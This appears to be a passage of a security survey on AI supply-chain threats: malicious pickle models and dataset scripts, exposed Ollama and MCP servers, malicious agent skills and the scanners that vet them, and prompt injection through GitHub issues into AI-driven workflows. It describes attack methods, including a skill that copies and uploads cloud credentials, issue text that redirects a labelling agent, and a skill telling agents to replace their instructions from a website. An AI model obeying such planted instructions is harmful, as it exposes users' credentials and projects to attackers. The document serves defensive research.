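Downloaded models can carry malicious code because many developers save models with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call any function on the computer. An attacker can add a call that connects to the attacker's machine as soon as someone loads the file. More than 55% of the model files on Hugging Face relied on pickle. Datasets carried a similar risk, because some came with a loading script that ran by default.

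Zhao and colleagues built a scanner, MalHug, and ran it for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts suspicious code from a file without running it, then traces where data would go. For instance, code that reads a computer's settings may be harmless, but it probably isn't if it sends them to an outside server. Lastly, MalHug looks for known patterns of malicious commands.

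The scan covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. It found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800, and 9 malicious dataset loading scripts. That is about one in 20,000 datasets overall, or one in 730 among the 6,578 that had a loading script. One script stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Ten models from one account gave machines in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland remote control of the user's computer. Their author had labelled them "for research use", but they connected to outside servers.

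Some of the flagged code was researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm, so the number of real attacks is probably below 100. It could also be higher, because Zhao and colleagues had no set of known malicious files to measure MalHug's recall against, and the tool might have missed a well-disguised attack. A simple list of dangerous functions makes a poor detector, because the function getattr alone accounted for 91% of the risky calls in the scanned files, and the researchers found no malicious use of it.

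Hugging Face has developed a safer format, Safetensors, which stores only a model's numbers, so the file contains no code to run. Hugging Face also planned to stop running dataset scripts unless the user explicitly agreed. Both measures protect users without requiring anyone to recognise a malicious file.

### Models left open to the internet

The group's count of exposed services concerns neglect by the people who run models. In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) used a search engine for internet-connected machines to find 320,102 publicly reachable LLM services in April 2025. Nearly half ran Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama has no built-in password check, so a stranger who can reach the service may be able to use or delete the model. Ollama services answered over 35% of the requests the researchers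 sent without logging in. More than 40% of all the services used unencrypted connections.

The number of Ollama services found depends heavily on the method. Hou and colleagues' search index listed 155,423 on 20 April 2025. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the whole IPv4 internet address space almost every day for a year and found at most 16,821 live at once. That peak came five days after the index count, which was about nine times higher. An index can keep listing a machine after it has gone offline, which probably explains much of the gap. Over the full year, Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 different addresses, of which 26.4% appeared on only one day.

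Contacting the systems daily also shows whether owners fix them, which a single count can't. Xu and colleagues found that, for five known vulnerabilities, owners upgraded at most 2.9% of the affected addresses to a safe version. Security improved mainly because newer machines replaced old ones. This fits the group's earlier finding that known flaws affected nearly half of the reachable services it checked. The two studies differ on why the services are exposed. Hou and colleagues blame Ollama's default settings, while Xu and colleagues point out that a standard installation accepts connections only from the same computer. The exposure comes from the official Docker package (a ready-made version for servers) and from tutorials that tell people to open the service up.

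### From presence to harm

A count establishes that something is present and gives some idea of its scale. The 91 models show that malicious files got past Hugging Face's own scanning, which a threat model could not have shown. A count is much weaker evidence of harm, because someone still has to find the model and load it on a machine where the malicious code works, and the attacker has to make use of the result. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often any of this happened.

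Usage figures help only a little in judging harm. One Character.AI app that Hou and colleagues flagged had over 31 million interactions, but a person who looks for a violent story and gets one has not been attacked. The Chrome password stealer could do more damage with just a few downloads. Counting both as "malicious" hides whether an item attacks its users, which is the difference that matters most to them.

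Evidence of harm has to come from incidents or from observing attackers, and some exists for exposed models. SC Media reports that the security company Pillar Security found attackers targeting exposed AI services in a campaign it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The same article cites an analysis by the security firms SentinelOne and Censys, which found that 48% of the Ollama hosts online could call tools. An intruder on one of those machines may be able to run code or reach other systems, as well as use up the owner's computing power.

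## Scans of agent tools, and the case for platform vetting

Agent skills are harder to scan than model files because they can do harm through plain-language instructions as well as code. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for these skills that Haoyu Wang's group built in March 2026. The paper's example is a skill that claims to fix remote access problems but steals the user's login details for Amazon's cloud service.

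The skill has three files. The instructions tell the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic information. The settings specify a folder for the bundle and a server to send it to, and include a command that copies the user's Amazon credentials into the folder. A script then uploads everything in the folder. Legitimate troubleshooting tools also collect and upload files, and many cloud tools have good reason to read that credentials file. The theft is clear only to someone who reads all three files and notices that the script uploads the copied credentials.

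MalSkills first lists every sensitive operation in a skill, such as reading a file, running a command or contacting a server. Fixed rules find the operations in code, and a language model looks for any the rules miss, including those described only in prose. It then builds a graph that links each operation to the data it uses, across all the files. In the example, the graph contains a path from the credentials file through the bundle to an outside server. Finally, MalSkills compares such paths with known attack patterns, and a language model classifies the behaviour as malicious or not, given its context.

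### Benchmark rates and the real scan

Wang and colleagues tested MalSkills on 100 malicious skills from publicly reported attacks and 100 popular harmless ones. It caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless ones. The closest competitor, a scanner from Cisco, caught 96 malicious skills but wrongly flagged 23 harmless ones.

The researchers then scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. MalSkills flagged 620, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand and confirmed 400 as malicious. The other 220 were false alarms, a false positive rate of about 0.15%, since almost all the scanned skills were presumably harmless. A rate of 5% would have produced about 7,500 false alarms.

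Chance doesn't explain the gap, because even a true false positive rate of 1.6%, near the bottom of the plausible range given five errors in 100, would have meant about 2,400 false alarms. The harmless skills in the benchmark were probably unusual, since they were popular ones and the scanner's mistakes were mostly on skills with installation steps, scheduled tasks or web scraping. If the false positive rate didn't carry over to the registries, the recall may not have either. The number of malicious skills among the 149,488 that MalSkills didn't flag is unknown.

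The benchmark also provides little evidence about well-hidden attacks. Wang and colleagues removed the scanner's four main components one at a time. Without the language model that looks for operations, MalSkills caught 91 malicious skills instead of 92, and without the pattern matching its results did not change. But recall fell to 0.27 without the fixed rules for finding operations, and the false positive rate rose to 0.49 without the language model that makes the final judgement. Wang and colleagues point out that the test skills came from attacks people had already discovered, which tend to be explicit enough for fixed rules to catch. The language model that looks for operations is meant for subtler attacks, and the benchmark may contain few of them.

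### Why estimates of malicious skills differ

The 400 confirmed skills are 0.27% of those scanned. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills among 134,934, or about 0.1%. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Snyk, confirmed 76 among 3,984, or 1.9%. The highest figure is Cisco's estimate, cited in *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), that one campaign, ClawHavoc, had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, making up roughly 20% of the registry.

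Much of the difference comes from the date. If 800 skills were 20% of ClawHub, it held about 4,000 at the time, close to Snyk's count in early February 2026. By March, ClawHub had hosted more than 30,000, so the same 800 would have been under 3%.

Duplicates also affect the counts, because attackers upload the same skill many times. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious samples from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained once they removed identical copies. Snyk's researchers counted a copy separately if it had a new name or author.

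The studies also disagree about what to call malicious. Snyk's scanners found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, seven times the share its researchers confirmed as malicious. Etteib and colleagues reviewed 359 flagged skills and could not reach a verdict on 121. They put another 80 in a separate category for hacking tools that don't attack their own user. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 157 skills that an earlier survey had labelled malicious and confirmed only 95. Some of the disagreement comes from skills that have dangerous capabilities but whose authors meant no harm. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not measured intent and capability separately in the same marketplace.

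Malicious skills therefore probably make up well below 1% of distinct skills across the large registries, though the share rises much higher when attackers upload in bulk. These counts include only skills that a scanner flagged and a person then confirmed, so the true share could be higher.

### From a public comment to a project's permissions

A malicious skill has to get onto the user's machine, but in some software projects an attacker only has to post a comment. GitHub Actions is a service that runs tasks automatically when something happens in a project, such as a stranger opening an issue (a public bug report or request). Maintainers write the steps in a file called a workflow, often using ready-made steps called actions. Some actions now call an AI model or agent.

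*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports one such vulnerability in the project for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When anyone opened an issue, a workflow copied its title and text into a prompt that asked Codex to choose labels. A later step read the answer and applied the labels using the project's permissions. An attacker could put instructions in the issue to try to redirect the agent, or to shape its answer and so control the later step. The action had a setting to limit who could trigger it, but the workflow allowed everyone.

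The group's tool for finding such flaws, TaintAWI, traces text from public sources through a workflow without running it. It reported 519 flaws in 13,392 workflows, and the researchers judged 496 of them exploitable under their threat model. These findings show where an attack could enter, but not that one would succeed, because TaintAWI assumes that public text in a prompt can influence the model's answer. A model that ignored the planted instructions would block some of the routes. In 391 cases the attacker could affect actions on GitHub, including minor ones such as adding labels, and in 307 cases the route led to running commands or tools.

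The limited response from maintainers supports the findings. Of the 496 flaws, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers prioritized 187 of these, but 102 of the projects had no private channel for reports. They formally reported the other 85 and received 26 replies, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases. The lack of replies to the other reports is not evidence for or against them.

Two earlier incidents show the damage this kind of flaw can do. In cases that the security company Aikido named PromptPwnd, text in issues and proposed code changes reached agents that could run commands or edit projects, which could expose secret keys. In Clinejection, analysed by Snyk, an attack that began with a stranger's issue compromised a release workflow. This made it possible to publish an unauthorised package, which could affect everyone who installed the software.

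Wang and colleagues report that only 21 of 1,033 reusable actions had explicit controls over who could trigger them. This somewhat overstates the gap, because 301 of those actions didn't use a language model and only 292 had the features that make this attack possible. But even if all 21 were among the 292, about 93% of the relevant actions would have lacked such controls.

The controls seem to make a large difference. Anthropic's claude-code-action, which has them, appeared in 5,212 workflows and accounted for 13 of the flaws, while GitHub's ai-inference, which doesn't, appeared in 795 and accounted for 393. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people use the two for different jobs, and some of the flawed workflows look like copies. Seven of the 26 cases that received a reply involved a file called summary.yml, which suggests a shared template. But the researchers' other figures also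 suggest that built-in controls help. Of 881 workflows in which public text could reach a model, controls built into the action protected 335, while checks that maintainers had added protected only 56.

### What the group recommends

Most of the group's advice is to build protection into shared parts so that it doesn't depend on each user. Wang and colleagues want the publishers of actions to restrict by default who can trigger them, and to keep the maintainer's instructions separate from public text. They also want publishers to limit the model's output to a fixed set of answers where possible, because an attacker can do little with a workflow that can only choose from a list of approved labels.

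They advise maintainers to check who is making a request, grant as few permissions as possible, and not rely on telling the model to ignore malicious instructions. They also suggest giving the agent an issue's number, so that it fetches the text itself through a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainer's prompt, but the agent still reads them, and tests of indirect injection show that agents often obey instructions in text they fetch.

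Wang and colleagues conclude from MalSkills that registries' scanners must examine a skill's files together. In its earlier threat model for MCP, the group proposed signed records that tie a server's name to a verified publisher. This would require the protocol's maintainers and registries to agree on a system.

The papers on MalSkills and TaintAWI make no proposals for regulators. The EU's Digital Services Act, which probably covers many registries, requires sites that host users' content to deal with reports of illegal material, but not to check every listing in advance.

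### Whether registries' scanners work

Three of the seven registries in the MalSkills scan said that they already checked skills, yet they held 262 of the 400 confirmed malicious ones, none of them previously disclosed. This shows that malicious skills get past the checks. It doesn't show that the checks are useless, because the study has no count of what they kept out. A comparison between registries doesn't settle the matter either:

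| Registry | Security checks | Skills collected | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Yes | 37,858 | 230 | 0.61% |
| Skills Directory | Yes | 34,092 | 25 | 0.07% |
| Skills.sh | Yes | 30,789 | 7 | 0.02% |
| SkillsLLM | Not stated | 30,734 | 25 | 0.08% |
| Smithery | Not stated | 10,598 | 20 | 0.19% |
| SkillsMP | None | 11,064 | 35 | 0.32% |
| Skills.rest | None | 9,643 | 58 | 0.60% |

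The counts come from Wang and colleagues, and the two entries of "None" come from Yang and colleagues. The shares are approximate because the collected totals include some duplicates. Two of the registries with checks have very low shares, which is consistent with effective vetting. But ClawHub also has checks, and its share is the highest, perhaps because attackers have concentrated on it.

Direct tests of the scanners are more informative. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, four of which registries use, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner never flagged a harmless skill but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. Cisco's scanner did best of the four that registries use. With its best model, it missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones, fairly close to its results in the MalSkills benchmark.

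ClawHub also runs scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent, so 7.4% is not the catch rate for the whole site. Yang and colleagues had NVIDIA's reports for roughly 85,000 ClawHub skills, and the scanner advised against installing 45.8% of them. If the true share of malicious skills is close to 1%, almost all of those warnings are for skills that are not malicious. Users who see warnings on nearly half of all skills will probably learn to ignore them.

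Other scanners raise few false alarms but miss most attacks. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested Snyk's scanner, which Skills.sh uses, and VirusTotal, which ClawHub has used. Snyk's scanner caught 28.7% of 3,944 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 82 of 4,000 harmless ones, while VirusTotal caught 21.6% and wrongly flagged 4. Scanners also give conflicting results. In *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), Cao, Lu and colleagues found that 19.6% of ClawHub's software-engineering skills were marked suspicious by both VirusTotal and NVIDIA's scanner, and another 28.7% by only one of the two.

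Yang and colleagues also looked into why the scanners fail. Many false alarms came from treating any use of credentials as theft. One scanner blocked a phone-call service because the skill sent an access key back to the company that had issued it, as a normal login does. Of the attacks that scanners using language models let through, the scanners had detected 64% to 90%, depending on the scanner. One scanner often passed skills that told users to download and run a malicious program, because the skill itself contained no code.

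Mistakes like these are partly fixable. Yang and colleagues rewrote one scanner's prompt while keeping the same model. On one set of 150 harmless skills, its false alarms fell from about 66 to 9. The scanner also missed fewer attacks. But results varied by model and dataset, and some scanners were unstable. When the researchers ran Tencent's scanner three times on one set of real skills, its verdict changed for 64% of them.

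Removing malicious skills after a report seems to work better than catching them beforehand. By the time Snyk published its findings, 68 of the 76 skills it had confirmed as malicious were no longer available on ClawHub, much as OpenAI had removed many of the GPT Store apps that Wang's group reported. Removal does not protect users who had already installed a skill.

### Logins on MCP servers

A platform can also protect users through its default settings, without judging whether each tool is malicious. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found that 53 of the 56 reachable MCP servers (95%) on Smithery, a commercial hosting platform, required a login in June 2025. The other three failed to connect, so none was open to strangers. Among 20 reachable servers from the official MCP registry, which were hosted elsewhere, 10 required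 a login.

Smithery puts a shared login system in front of every server it hosts, so this default is a likely cause of the difference. Sohail cautions that Smithery may also attract more careful developers. According to *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), popular services such as Vercel and Railway do not require a login, so the finding doesn't extend to commercial hosting in general.

Padilla tested 414 MCP servers on the open internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard login system. The sample probably overrepresents open servers because they are easier to test, and some of the servers may use another kind of login. Padilla also found 68 flaws serious enough to report, including some that could let an attacker read a database. Of 464 servers that Padilla had confirmed in one round of tests, 41.6% were gone three days later, so a registry's records can go out of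 date within a week.

A login is also not enough if the server doesn't check who sends each later request. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 6,137 MCP servers and found that 46.4% had no authorisation check or reused an earlier approval for later requests. If the programmer's assistant logs in to such a server, another program that can reach the server may be able to act with the programmer's access.

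### What vetting costs

Snyk's researchers recommend that registries hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. They found critical problems in 13.4% of the skills they scanned, and the same rate would mean about 5,000 reviews for the ClawHub skills in the MalSkills scan. Snyk's researchers scanned fewer than 4,000 skills and did not have time to review everything they flagged. A registry that can't keep up has to delay honest developers, let skills through unchecked or accept only authors it already trusts. The last option would favour established companies and give up much of the openness that made these registries grow.

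Restricting access can also make independent checks harder. Sohail couldn't scan the tools on Smithery's servers because the servers require logins. Sohail could scan only seven servers in the whole sample, and all seven passed, so the study provides almost no evidence about how common malicious tools are.

Even a perfect check covers only the content available to the registry at the time. Snyk's researchers found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills, and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones, relied on outside content that could change the agent's behaviour later. One skill connected agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and told them to check its website regularly and replace their instructions with any newer version. Whoever controlled the website could give new instructions to every agent that used the skill. A registry can rescan each version that an author uploads, but it can't catch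 these updates because agents download them directly from the website.
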